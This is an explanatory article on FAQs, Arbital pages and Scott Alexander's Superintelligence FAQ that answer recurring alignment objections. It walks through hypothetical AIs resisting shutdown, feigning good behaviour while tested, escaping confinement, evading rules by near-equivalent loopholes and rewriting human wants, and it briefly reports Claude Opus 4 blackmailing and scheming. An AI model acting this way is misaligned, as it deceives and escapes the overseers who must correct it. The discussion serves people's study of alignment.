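# Question-and-answer resources for recurring AI alignment objections

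## Which objections keep coming back, and why write standing answers to them?

Alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue what its designers or users intend. Much of the writing about it concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI much more capable than any human across most kinds of thinking. Newcomers tend to raise the same doubts and propose the same remedies, many of them beginning "why not just…". Since at least 2001, people working on the problem have written standing answers they can refer newcomers to. These now include pages of frequently asked questions (FAQs), an online encyclopedia, explainer videos and a chatbot.

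The definitions of alignment and superintelligence are not quite settled. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defines alignment as ensuring that AI systems "reliably pursue human values and interests". This requires more than following a user's intentions, since an AI that faithfully helped a fraudster would do what its user intended but serve nobody else's interests. For superintelligence, many writers start from philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 definition, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Luke Muehlhauser adopted that wording in the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, written for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and conceded that "much" and "practically" are vague.

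### The worry behind the objections

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sets out the worry in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). In what he calls the standard model of AI, people specify a fixed objective and build a machine that pursues it. Russell argues that nobody can specify the objective completely and correctly, or foresee all the harm a machine will do in pursuit of a faulty one. He gives the present-day example of social media algorithms that optimise for clicks and have learned to get them by manipulating users' preferences. He fears the same mistake in a system that acts across the whole world with more than human ability.

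The worry grows with a further claim, instrumental convergence, which holds that very different goals lead to the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Russell imagines two machines, one that maximises the number of paper clips and one that maximises the number of known digits of pi. Extra computers and electricity help with both goals, and neither machine makes further progress once it stops running. Muehlhauser's FAQ adds self-improvement and preserving the original goals to these subgoals, and cites Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* for the argument.

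An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down without resisting. If instrumental convergence holds, designers cannot assume that an AI will be corrigible by default.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has said that AIs will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that self-preservation arises as a subgoal of whatever objective people do build in. Of the 111 AI experts Field surveyed, 51% agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, although 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence".

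### Eight recurring objections

A recurring objection is a doubt or proposed fix that newcomers keep raising independently. These eight are common, and each sounds somewhat plausible at first.

- Why not just turn it off? Every computer people use today has a power supply that somebody can cut.
- Why not keep it in a sealed computer with no internet connection? A program that can only put text on a screen seems to have no means of doing anything else.
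- Why not give it rules? Laws keep most people in line, and a computer, unlike a person, carries out its instructions to the letter.
- Why not tell it to do what we want? A machine clever enough to outthink us should be clever enough to understand a plain request.
- Why not test it while it is still weak? Engineers test aircraft before passengers board them, and a weak system's mistakes cost little.
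- Why not raise it like a child? Children are not born knowing right from wrong, and most of them grow into decent adults if decent people bring them up.
- Why not govern it like a company? Large companies already command more money and expertise than any one person, and governments restrain them with laws, audits and fines.
- Why not let it work out morality for itself? People seem to understand right and wrong better as they learn and reflect, so a mind that surpassed ours ought to understand them better still.

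Nobody appears to have counted how often newcomers raise each of these objections, so the list is a selection. The one raised most often may be that we could just switch the AI off. Russell calls this perhaps the most common response among AI researchers, and he notes that Alan Turing had already mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments", without putting much faith in it.

Field used a language model to extract the main objections from transcripts of 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had held with AI experts, then reworked the top nine into statements for people to rate. The survey went by email to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Of those who replied, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". The exact figure deserves little weight, because the response rate was about 10% and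 people who care about the topic may have been likelier to answer. But it does show that the idea is not confined to laypeople, and that a "newcomer" to alignment can have years of machine learning experience.

### Doubts about the risk and fixes for it

Some people who say "why not just…" doubt that there is a problem, while others accept the problem and are offering a solution. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a long passage in which Russell separates the two. When Russell describes the risk to a technical audience, he hears three kinds of objection. The first is denial, which says the problem cannot be real. The second is deflection, which says the problem is real but people should not work on it, because it is unsolvable or because something else matters more. The third is an instant solution, such as "But can't we just do ABC?"

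Some well-known objections deny the risk from AI without proposing a way to make AI safe. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Kevin Kelly, founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists) is too far away to be worth worrying about.

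The eight objections above are phrased as proposals, but several can also be used to deny the risk. "We can turn it off" may be a safety plan or a reason to think no plan is necessary. Yampolskiy, who sorted some 35 objections into six categories, lists the off switch under technical objections to the risk, next to "AI Can be Just a Tool". Field likewise found that people who believed we could turn AI off tended to believe that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that talk of catastrophe is overstated.

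The idea that a machine could work out morality for itself is also used both as a proposed fix and as a reason to doubt the risk. Russell's list of flawed suggestions, which Yampolskiy cites, includes letting an AI system choose its own objectives as a fix. *aisafety.info, the Table of Content*, a reader's regrouping of the questions on a large question-and-answer site, puts "Wouldn't a superintelligence be wise?" under the doubt that superintelligence is risky at all.

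It is difficult to write one answer for readers who disagree about whether AI is dangerous. Readers who see no danger first need a reason to believe in one, and an account of how a particular safeguard might fail will seem irrelevant to them. Readers who already accept the danger want that account and will skip the argument that the danger exists.

### Why the same ideas return

People new to alignment start from common sense, which offers only a few comparisons, such as appliances, prisoners, employees, children and companies. Each newcomer will reach for one of these within minutes, unaware that others have done the same. The ideas are not foolish, and Russell remarks that some of the instant solutions come close, perhaps by accident, to identifying the real problem.

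*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (MIRI's earlier name), ends with an FAQ that includes a script of a conversation he kept having, which he called the "Standard" discussion. Somebody asks what happens if the AI decides to do something that only a human would want. Yudkowsky explains that evolution gave humans that instinct and that instincts do not appear in source code by themselves. The other person answers that the behaviour is useful, so the AI will adopt it anyway, and the exchange repeats. He left blanks in the script for the instinct, because only that changed from one conversation to the next.

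In 2001, the question Yudkowsky said he heard most often was whether an AI's subgoals might override its main goals, which is not among the eight above. Most of his FAQ deals with the assumption that AIs will be selfish, feel pleasure and pain, or otherwise resemble people. Some of the objections evidently change with the audience. But the repetition has continued. Twenty-one years later, a contributor to LessWrong, the forum where much alignment discussion takes place, published a post titled *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (johnswentworth, 2022).

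Good replies already existed, but many were deep in discussion threads. When Muehlhauser announced his FAQ on LessWrong, under its first title, *Singularity FAQ*, one reader objected to a sentence stating that a machine forbidden to thwart human desires could simply rewire them. The reader pointed out that people desire to keep the desires they have, so the rewiring would itself break the rule. Another participant worked through three ways of reading the rule and explained how each would go wrong. That reply is more careful than anything the FAQ offers on the point, but the FAQ still has the original sentence and includes none of the exchange.

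A standing answer saves experts from typing the same reply again and newcomers from finding the right thread. Yudkowsky meant his FAQ for people without time to read the whole paper, and for people whose objections were so strong that they would not read on without "some assurance that we've at least considered the question". The FAQ was 27 kilobytes long in the first circulated version of the 740-kilobyte work.

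Separate entries, each a page, numbered answer or video that replies to one question, also let readers begin with their own objection, while an essay presents its points in a single order. In *AGI Ruin*, a later essay, Yudkowsky complained that people arrive with different ideas of why AGI would be survivable and each want a different point addressed first.

It is unclear how much standing answers change minds. Field found that people who knew alignment vocabulary were less likely to agree with common objections. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, agreed that we can always turn an AI off, against 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from not having encountered the arguments, but the correlation could also arise if people who already worried about AI were more likely to read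 about it. Field also had respondents read a short passage about AI, and their opinions barely changed.

### The FAQs before 2015

Muehlhauser's FAQ was the fullest of the early institutional ones. The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser* profile lists a Singularity FAQ among his writings and describes him as the Singularity Institute's executive director. The FAQ's newest references date from 2011, so he probably wrote it that year. Most of its 22 entries explain terms or survey predictions, but four discuss fixes a newcomer might suggest: keeping the machine in a box, programming it not to harm us, having it maximise pleasure or satisfied desires, and teaching it morals from examples. No entry discusses switching the machine off.

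Muehlhauser revised the text in public. One LessWrong reader warned that it was still "a few inferential leaps" ahead of its likely audience, who might not know that a simulated brain could run faster than a real one. In response, Muehlhauser added a parenthesis on the speed of computer circuits, which is still there. Another commenter reminded him that readers can enter an FAQ at any question, so no entry should depend on an earlier one. The post *FAI FAQ draft* later invited comments on one entry from a forthcoming successor about "Friendly AI", the term then used for AI that has a good effect on humanity. The entry reused sentences from the older page.

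### Four tests for a set of answers

A reader can put four questions to any collection of standing answers, and the early FAQs already show why each is worth asking.

1. How did the authors choose the entries? Yudkowsky drew on questions that people had put to him, which is a sound method as long as those people resemble the ones who will come next. Muehlhauser's omission of the off switch shows how easily a popular objection can slip through.
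2. How do they maintain the entries? The footer of MIRI's FAQ gives 2013 as the last year in which the page was current and November 2015 as the date of its last modification, with a warning that it may no longer represent the views of MIRI or of Muehlhauser.
3. Can a reader trace an answer to its sources? Source tracing means following a claim back to the paper, book or post that first made or tested it. Muehlhauser supplied 62 numbered references, far more than most web pages carry. Even so, his story of a machine that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones when its builders wanted it to spot tanks leads only to a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky, and the FAQ names no experimenters. A reader of the *FAI FAQ draft* searched Google Scholar for one of its references and gave up after five pages of results. The reply was a list of sources and a promise to provide them in the final version.
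4. Do newcomers read the answers before proposing ideas? This is what the whole effort is for, and it is the hardest of the four to check. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), the emailed announcement of his paper, Yudkowsky "politely requested" that readers look through the FAQ before sending comments, since he had already heard "quite a few questions". Whether they did is unknown, and direct evidence on the point is thin for the later resources too.

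## How did Arbital try to explain alignment, and why did people stop writing for it?

An FAQ gives every reader the same answer, although some need the basics and others the technical details. Yudkowsky designed Arbital, an online encyclopedia active from 2015 to 2017, to give each reader an explanation suited to what they already knew. The fullest account of the project is *Arbital postmortem* (2018) by Alexei Andreev, who founded the company and wrote the first version of its software. He warns that his memory for dates is hazy, but Yudkowsky and the other two team members reviewed the text.

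### From encyclopedia to discussion site

Yudkowsky pitched the idea for Arbital to Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked into earlier attempts to organise knowledge with software, found that nearly all of them were defunct, and said no. He changed his mind in January 2015 because he had no better startup idea. He reasoned that, at worst, he would build a tool useful only to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code.

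By that summer they had a plan with five parts, to tackle roughly in this order:

- Explanations: pages that teach a concept, where Wikipedia's pages list facts, in a sequence tailored to each reader.
- Debate: comments and good discussion, all in one place.
- Notifications: alerts about new comments, articles and proposed edits.
- Rating: a way to find the good pages that people could not easily game.
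- Karma: scores for users, which would affect what each user could do on the site.

Yudkowsky described the whole vision in a 55-page document. According to an estimate in the comments under the postmortem, the team built perhaps 15% of it.

Arbital's team most wanted to explain AI safety. But they reasoned that a site containing only AI safety, most of it by Yudkowsky, would never be widely used or have its content widely accepted. So in spring 2016, when Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined, the team made intuitive explanations of mathematics its main subject. It hosted a writing party, according to Arbital's *To math explanations and beyond!* (2016), and invited anyone to submit a page.

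At the height of this period, about a dozen regular users wrote a few pages each week. Andreev does not remember the exact readership but estimates 50 to 200 people a day, most of them redirected from Yudkowsky's older guide to Bayes' theorem. In Freethought Blogs' *Back to Basics* (2018), a blogger describes looking for the old guide to send to a friend and finding a notice at the top pointing to Arbital's replacement. The blogger liked how the new guide adjusted to the reader's experience. Nobody seems to have recorded how many of the readers who came for Bayes' theorem went on to the alignment pages.

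In August 2016 the company raised $300,000 from about nine investors, most of whom invested because of Yudkowsky. Around the same time the team concluded that the project was going badly and stopped relying on Yudkowsky for product decisions. It then switched from explanations to discussion. The announcement, *Arbital as single conversational locus* (alexei and Eric B, 2016), offered a closed beta that would admit people a few at a time. It also included a guess that LessWrong would one day be archived and officially replaced by Arbital.

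Andreev burned out in early 2017 and took a month off. He came back convinced that people who said they wanted better online debate would not work for it. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue with the existing plan, and they left. Andreev spent the rest of the year on a blogging site he describes as Tumblr for mathematicians, found he could not work on it, and gave up. He arranged for the software to go to MIRI.

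### How a page worked

*Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) is the best example of how Arbital worked, because the team wrote it partly to show off the platform. The page explains the law of probability that determines how far people should revise a belief when they see new evidence.

A reader who hovered over a link to the page saw a summary without having to open it, and authors could write several summaries for different readers. The plain one is about a murder. Professor Plum is twice as likely as Miss Scarlet to be the killer, but when he kills he is only a quarter as likely to use poison. The victim was poisoned, so Plum is now half as likely as Scarlet to be guilty, since 2 × 1/4 = 1/2. The technical summary gives the same rule in symbols, for two hypotheses h₁ and h₂ and a piece of evidence e:

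P(h₁ | e) / P(h₂ | e) = P(h₁) / P(h₂) × P(e | h₁) / P(e | h₂)

Arbital showed other versions of a page as tabs, which it called lenses. In Arbital's own example, the main page on the derivative would use limits and formal notation, and a lens would explain the same idea with tangents and plenty of pictures.

Reading paths were the most ambitious feature. Authors marked which ideas each page taught and which it required. For every reader, Arbital stored each idea as "not known", "known" or "wanted". When somebody wanted to learn something, the software built a path, in steps that Arbital's documentation sets out:

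1. List the ideas the reader wants and remove any the reader already knows.
2. For each remaining idea, pick a page that teaches it.
3. Look up what those pages require, and repeat the process for those ideas.
4. Put the pages in an order that teaches every idea before a page that depends on it.

Readers of Arbital's guide to Bayes' rule begin by choosing which of four descriptions fits them. Those who read algebra easily and want only the basics, fast, get one page. Those who want a basic understanding at a reasonable pace get three pages, those who are also curious about why people consider the rule so important get eight, and those who want everything get twelve. On its promotional page, Arbital promised to tailor explanations of AI safety in the same way, with technical details for readers who could follow the notation.

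Writers could link to pages that did not exist yet, and these links appeared in red. *Author's guide to Arbital* (Andreev, 2016) recommended them to contributors who had no topic in mind. The front page was supposed to list the most-linked missing pages, although one commenter on the guide could not find the list.

Readers could also vote on claims. On a page titled "Vitamin D helps prevent cancer", they would give a probability, and on one proposing that countries with unstable currencies switch to Bitcoin, they would say how strongly they agreed. Each vote was visible with the voter's name.

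Arbital's most promising feature for handling recurring objections was its question-and-answer system. A reader who typed a question saw similar ones that people had already asked, and a new question got its own page for answers. In 2016 the team also let readers select a passage and attach a question to it, hoping to build what Arbital called "a collection of canonical questions and answers", which is close to what newcomers to alignment need. But so few people used the site that hardly any questions came in, and Andreev writes that maintaining the feature felt pointless. One reader of the Bayes page, who got two slightly different answers to one of its examples, asked in the ordinary comments where he had gone wrong.

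### One concept against many fixes

Yudkowsky chose most of the alignment topics himself. He was one of Arbital's most prolific authors and wrote roughly a quarter of a million words, mostly about alignment. Some pages come close to a recurring objection, such as those on the shutdown problem and on whether a corporation is a superintelligence. But he generally named and described a difficulty that he expected AI designers to face. Such a difficulty, if real, would make a whole group of similar proposed fixes fail.

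Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, for example, bears directly on "why not give it rules?" It opens with a story in which programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When the programmers make it more capable, it begins planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and add a penalty for administering heroin. The AI gets a little smarter and turns to cocaine. The programmers then add penalties for the other drugs on the prohibited list, and the AI starts thinking about how to invent a new drug.

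The programmers ban the AI from forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone. It then wants to build a separate machine to do the job, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run advertisements persuading people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more patch, the AI goes back to the garbage and all seems well. It becomes more capable until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. Then it notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

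The AI in this story ranks its options by how much happiness they produce, without any ill will toward the programmers. If they penalise one option, it still ranks the others the same way. Suppose heroin scores 90, cocaine 88 and jokes 10. A penalty of 100 takes heroin down to −10, so the AI switches to cocaine. In general, if the programmers penalise the plan that best serves the AI's goal, along with everything they think belongs with it, the next-best plan is likely to be the most similar one that escapes the penalty.

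Yudkowsky expects this to happen under three conditions. The AI must choose actions by their consequences, or search in some similar way. The domain must be too complicated for anyone to list all the neighbours of a forbidden plan, which rules out tic-tac-toe, where a designer can check every square. And the designers must be unable to define exactly what they want. Chess is complicated, but a program with an exact definition of winning does not need endless patches to specify which positions are good.

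He argues that people sometimes behave the same way. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often switch to a similar one that barely obeys the letter of the law. He concludes that "just exclude X" and "add a penalty term for X" fail for most problems in alignment. He would rather have designers approve a limited set of strategies and goals than permit everything outside a list of bans.

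The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments, though less than he might seem to. He thought that maximising a goal while penalising particular bad solutions "looks totally doomed", but he took this as a reason not to build such an AI and expected reasonable people not to try. He also warned that an AI researcher who hears about this difficulty may simply conclude that advanced AI will not pursue explicitly written goals. Yudkowsky replied that they might disagree about whether advanced AI systems will maximise anything over a wide range of options, which he thought they would. He promised to edit the page to say which assumptions the problem depends on, and it now does. Arbital did better here than Muehlhauser's FAQ, which never incorporated the careful exchange about rewiring desires.

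Christiano's warning still matters. Developers now shape their models largely by training them on text and feedback, and nobody maintains a list of penalties quite like the one in the story. How far the argument applies to these models depends on whether training produces systems that search widely for ways to reach a goal, and the page gives no evidence on that. A later forum post, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, asks whether an AI shown enough example patches could work out the other restrictions people would want. It leaves the question open and raises the possibility that the AI would learn to manipulate the human instead. A commenter there gave the real example of Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which several times found a nearby strategy after the rules of a naval wargame changed.

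The "nearest unblocked strategy" page uses one argument to answer dozens of proposals, but it is less useful as an answer to give newcomers. A person wondering "why not give it rules?" has no reason to look up that phrase, and anyone who does find the page has to deal with the terms "consequentialist", "policy space" and "utilons".

### Why so few people wrote for it

Andreev puts the shortage of writers first. Everyone he spoke to wanted to read intuitive explanations of mathematics, but almost nobody would spend the time writing them. Arbital had too few readers to attract writers, and too few good pages to attract readers. Pages were also hard to write because each had to stand alone and still fit into sequences with others. Many people read and loved the Bayes guide, but he could not tell whether that was because of Arbital's format or just Yudkowsky's writing. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote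 a similar guide to logarithms, but few other people could write that well, and even fewer had time to do it for free.

The postmortem also supports the view that Arbital had too many features. Greg Schwartz, a designer who helped simplify the site in 2015, kept urging Andreev to drop some of them, and Andreev now thinks Schwartz had spotted a deep problem. The team spent months adjusting reading paths to make about 30 pages "work in just the right way". The last page of Arbital's Bayes path still carries a note that the software is marking the wrong prerequisite. Andreev used to joke that they would end up with a website only one person in the world could use. Yet he still admires the finished software and thinks its features are a large part of what makes it good.

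Several readers of the postmortem thought the real mistake was building for so long without testing demand. One with startup experience said the team could have asked people to write explanations before there was a product, or put a single guide on a simple static web page to see whether readers wanted more. There had been early signs of weak demand. Andreev got a lukewarm response when he showed the project around in April 2015, and after the private launch for MIRI at the end of that year, it took many months for anyone there besides Yudkowsky to start using it.

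Yudkowsky answered that his design included incentives for writers, which the team never built. He added that he had never predicted the versions they did build would attract many users, and had said so at the time. That may be true, but nobody can check it now, because the incentives do not seem to have been published in any detail.

Qiaochu Yuan gave the most specific explanation. The team asked Yuan to write about mathematics in 2016, but Yuan made only a few minor edits. In a comment on the postmortem, Yuan compared Arbital with Math.StackExchange, a question-and-answer site where Yuan found writing almost too easy. There, somebody's question sets the topic, the answer can address that person's confusion, and thanks and upvotes follow quickly. An Arbital page seemed more like a Wikipedia article, written for no particular reader and with no credit for helping. Yuan also disliked both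 ways of contributing to a long sequence of pages, because writing a few meant depending on other people's explanations and writing them all meant keeping the whole sequence in mind for an abstract audience.

Yuan's account suggests that the neglected question-and-answer feature might have attracted writers as well as readers if people had been there to ask questions. But this is one person's recollection, more than a year later, of not writing for Arbital, and I know of no similar account from the dozen people who did.

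Wikipedia's contributors also write without a particular reader in view, so the lack of one cannot fully explain why people stopped writing for Arbital. An early organiser of the Czech Wikipedia argued in a comment on the postmortem that Wikipedia depends on a committed community in which good editors gain status, responsibility and power, and that Arbital had given this almost no thought. Andreev replied that Eric Bruylant had worked on it part time, but largely agreed. The essayist Gwern argues in *Proposal* (2024) that wikis usually have too few active editors to maintain several versions of a page, so the parallel versions are soon abandoned. He gives Arbital as an example.

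Most of these explanations concern mathematics. The alignment pages had a willing author but lacked readers. One commenter searched LessWrong for links to Arbital and found none outside the LessWrong wiki, although another commenter had included one in a post. A third thought Yudkowsky could have had ten or a hundred times the readers by sharing a good page on Facebook once a month, and guessed that he was holding back until the product was ready. Andreev came to think that AI safety had gained enough acceptance to do without the detour through mathematics. He wrote that if he returned to the area, he would build an explanation site for Yudkowsky and others writing about AI safety, but he thought the real bottleneck was "good content and people actually reading it".

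### The move to LessWrong

The site deteriorated after 2017. People could no longer register or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. In February 2025 the LessWrong team, working with MIRI, moved the public pages to LessWrong's wiki, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025). The team planned to redirect the old links once Yudkowsky approved.

LessWrong rebuilt several Arbital features for use on new pages, including lenses, custom hover summaries, red links and claims. Others, including reading paths and prerequisites, are available only on the imported pages, in a limited, read-only form. The team invited edits, especially to unfinished pages, but set "a substantially higher bar" for changes to good pages written in a single author's voice. Somebody who wants to rewrite such a page can add a lens instead. LessWrong orders lenses by number of likes, so a better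 version could eventually displace the original.

The team also picked about twenty pages, the ones it found most engaging and valuable, as a recommended reading sequence. It ordered them by its own taste and the reactions of paid test readers, aiming to ensure that somebody starting at the top would not miss any major prerequisite. The sequence was the same for everybody, whereas Yudkowsky had wanted software to build a separate path for each reader. "Nearest unblocked strategy" is tenth on the list. Neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI endorsed the selection.

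There is little sign of editing since. The text of "Nearest unblocked strategy" on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site, still matches Arbital's wording in 2026. LessWrong's revision history for the page records substantial changes, including an earlier title, "Nearest Unblocked Neighbor", and an earlier version of the happiness story with a genie in it, but the entries are undated and may all come from the years when Arbital was running. The Bayes guide still praises "Arbital's technology". The team put newer terms for dated vocabulary in its reading list. For example, the list's description of "Context disaster", a page about safety properties that hold in training and fail in use, notes that people would now call this misgeneralization.

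There is even less evidence about readers. The post presenting the sequence has 208 points on LessWrong, but these come from votes by forum members, many of whom already knew the subject, so the score is very weak evidence about newcomers. One member wanted to dispute a sentence about instrumental goals, but the article disappeared from view when he clicked the comment button.

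## How does the Superintelligence FAQ answer "why not just…", and what has followed it?

Yudkowsky wanted Arbital's software to choose a path for each reader. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, got part of the same effect with numbered headings in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a single long page "loosely adapted" from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It has 23 numbered questions, and when an answer is likely to raise a new doubt, the next question addresses that doubt one level deeper in the numbering. Question 2 asks whether it is too early to worry. The answer mentions a "fast takeoff", so 2.1 asks what that means, 2.1.2 asks why anyone should expect one, and 2.1.2.1 asks whether the argument just follows an exponential trend "off a cliff".

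This works well for a sceptic who starts at the top, but less well for somebody who arrives with a single objection. An early reader told Muehlhauser that people use FAQs in the second way. Anyone who jumps to 5.3, on giving the AI rules, reads about a machine that "still has a single-minded focus on curing cancer" and has to scroll back to find out why.

Alexander addresses six of the eight recurring objections, but not the suggestions to raise an AI like a child or govern it like a company.

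### A machine that understands but does not care

The first proposal is to keep the superintelligence on a sealed computer. Alexander grants the strongest version, an airtight chamber deep in a cave, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. But people build a superintelligence to use what it produces. If the experts ask for a cancer cure and inject millions of people with the chemical it suggests, the machine can affect the outside world despite its confinement. If they never act on its answers, the machine is safe but useless, and other teams go on building their own until one of them is careless. The reply assumes that nobody could check the chemical well enough beforehand, although drug trials are meant to do that. It also assumes that the machine would want to do harm, which Alexander discusses in section 4.

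That section begins with the idea that computers only do what people command, so a superintelligence in good hands should be safe. Alexander's example is a command to cure cancer. Programmers can't spell out the steps without already having the cure, so they have to give the machine the end result as its goal. The machine also needs a way to compare plans, and in the example it ranks them by how much cancer they remove, how quickly and with what probability. Launching the world's nuclear missiles beats medical research on all three counts. A human would reject that plan because humans care about thousands of other things, but the machine's calculation includes none of them.

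Alexander agrees with the objection that a superintelligence would realise nobody meant this. He argues that it would still have no reason to act on what people meant, because its programmers gave it the command and not the intention behind it. He compares this with people using condoms even though they know that evolution gave them a sex drive so that they would reproduce.

The comparison shows that a mind can understand the purpose behind its drives without adopting it. It gives less support to the other half of the reply, that the machine's goal will be the literal wording of the command. Humans ended up with a mixture of drives that used to lead to children, not a literal version of evolution's "goal".

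Alexander then distinguishes closed-ended goals, such as finding the first hundred digits of pi, from open-ended ones, such as finding as many digits as possible within a year. Suppose a machine can calculate one trillion digits in the year, or spend a month trying to take over a supercomputer 200 times as fast. If it succeeds, it has eleven months at the higher speed and finishes with about 183 trillion digits. If it loses only the month when it fails, the attempt produces more digits on average as long as the chance of success is above roughly 1 in 2,200. If failure leaves it with no digits at all, the chance needs to be above 1 in 183. The odds can be this low only because the goal counts nothing but digits. A machine that also gave some weight to obeying the law, or that was satisfied with a trillion digits, would not attempt the takeover.

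### The proposed fixes, one at a time

Section 5 asks whether there are "pretty easy ways" out. It opens with the off switch and goes on to four more proposals.

The next suggestion is to test the AI while it is weak. Alexander imagines a human-level AI that has the goal of calculating digits of pi and expects to become superintelligent later. If it grabs computers now, its handlers will probably catch it and reprogram it, and it will never calculate very many digits. If it behaves well, they may let it grow until it can take what it likes. A harmless AI and a patient one would therefore both pass the test. To behave this way, the patient AI must already have a long-term goal, foresee its own improvement and understand that people are watching.

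Alexander's second reason is simpler. An AI of ordinary ability that wants to cure cancer has no better option than becoming a doctor or a researcher, so watching it do so reveals little about what it would do with more options. This is the stronger of his two reasons because it applies even to an AI that has never considered deceiving anyone.

The Superintelligence FAQ next considers adding rules. In its example, the programmers tell the machine to cure cancer without killing anybody. It can follow the rule and have a 50% chance of success within five years, or delete the rule, launch the missiles and succeed today. If they forbid it to delete its rules, it builds a copy of itself without them. If they prevent that, it looks for loopholes in the wording. It might release a deadly virus and argue that the virus did the killing. If they forbid it to cause any human death, they may rule out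 the real cure, because one of the million people the cure saves will go on to murder someone.

Arbital's heroin story makes almost the same argument, except that its penalties are part of what the AI maximises, whereas Alexander's rule is not part of the goal and the machine neither understands nor values it. A reply to a 2011 LessWrong post, *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, openly states the assumption that an AI built to maximise utility (a numerical score for how well its goal is going) will treat any rule that lowers the score as an obstacle. The person who asked had skimmed the major articles for a rebuttal and could not find one. Five years later Alexander published one that newcomers could read, but he left the premise about how the AI works mostly implicit.

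The programmers might instead tell the AI to cure cancer in the way they want. Alexander answers that a superintelligence could change what they want. If persuading a programmer to favour nuclear war, or operating on the programmer's brain, takes less effort than medical research, the machine will do that and then cure cancer the way the programmer now wants. He expects "make us happy" to fail in a similar way, with everybody wired up to electrical stimulation. His reply assumes that the AI treats a person's wants as something it can adjust.

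Alexander answers "Maybe" to the proposal of specifying what people want now, before anybody has tampered with their brains. Nobody has shown that this proposal fails, but other proposals also sounded good until people thought about them longer, and nobody knows how to turn this one into code. The code would also have to work the first time, because a superintelligence with a faulty goal would resist correction. If it did work, whoever gave the orders would have enormous power. Alexander gives the example of Google's chief executive telling the machine to take over the world. This last worry is the only one in the section that does not depend on a machine that takes its instructions literally.

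Alexander ends by suggesting that a good solution might be a superintelligence that shares human morality and so needs no commands. One way to build it might be to point it at "that thing that makes intuitive sense to humans but is hard to explain" and ask it to fill in the details. This is close to the recurring objection that the AI could work out morality for itself. Alexander thinks this approach would be hard to code and that one bug could be disastrous, but he calls it one of the few satisfying designs if it worked.

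### What readers said against it

LessWrong readers have most strongly challenged the FAQ's idea of a machine that takes its goals literally. One asked whether any evidence supports the jump from "cure cancer" to nuclear war. The reader understood that modern AI systems represent a sentence's meaning as a point in a high-dimensional space, where "cure cancer" should be far from "nuke humanity". The reader suggested that a designer could make the reward shrink exponentially as an action's meaning moves away from the goal's.

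The commenter who replies on the page concedes a good deal, saying the original warnings assumed people would build AI purely by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. Nobody now tries to get a cancer cure from a system that has not first learned language. But developers still use reinforcement learning on systems that have learned language, and these can still behave unexpectedly outside the conditions they were trained in.

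Alexander already grants that the machine understands, so he could also reply that measuring the distance between meanings helps only if the measurement steers what the system does. Even then, a capable system might find harmful plans that score as close to the goal. Still, language models learn from human writing and so start with a great deal of information about what people mean by a request, which makes "computers do exactly what you tell them" a poor description of them.

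The post *Alignment will happen by default* takes the objection further. Its author is "fairly convinced" that developers are already getting AIs to do what people intend, since the models stay "really nice and somewhat naive" as companies apply more and more reinforcement learning. If that holds, the counter-reply above is much weaker. MIRI, in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, answers that a model with strange drives would also be helpful in ordinary use, so people should look at unusual cases. Its list begins with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailing, scheming and writing worms (programs that copy themselves between computers). Such cases show that models that are pleasant in everyday use can still behave badly, but not that they have a single hidden goal of the kind Alexander's machine has.

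Another reader complained that Alexander never discusses agency, an AI's capacity to form and pursue goals. The reader preferred a later essay series, *AGI safety from first principles*, which argues that agency will not arise unless training selects for it. The criticism is fair, since Alexander gives his machine a goal in the first example and never asks where goals come from. But companies now train AI systems to carry out long tasks with little supervision, so a good deal of the selection for agency is deliberate.

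A third objection is that if an AI can hack into a nuclear base, so can a person, and people have a long record of killing one another. Another commenter agreed and worried more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Alexander's answers in section 3, however, rely on a superintelligence finding methods that humans cannot, just as lions could not have foreseen nuclear weapons. That would explain why a world can survive murderous humans but not a hostile superintelligence. Nuclear missiles are therefore a poor example, because humans already have them.

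A reader of Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, raised a related doubt in the comments on *AI Persuasion Experiment* (2016), a post that asked readers to read one of several essays on AI risk. The reader could not see how a machine for making paper clips would learn that it should steal money, hack other factories and manipulate people before anybody noticed. If its makers taught it only manufacturing, it would lack those skills, and if they taught it everything, they would surely give it more than one task. Another reader replied that the paper clips were only a simplified example, and that adding goals does not make a machine safer unless some of them protect human wellbeing.

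### Did the question format help?

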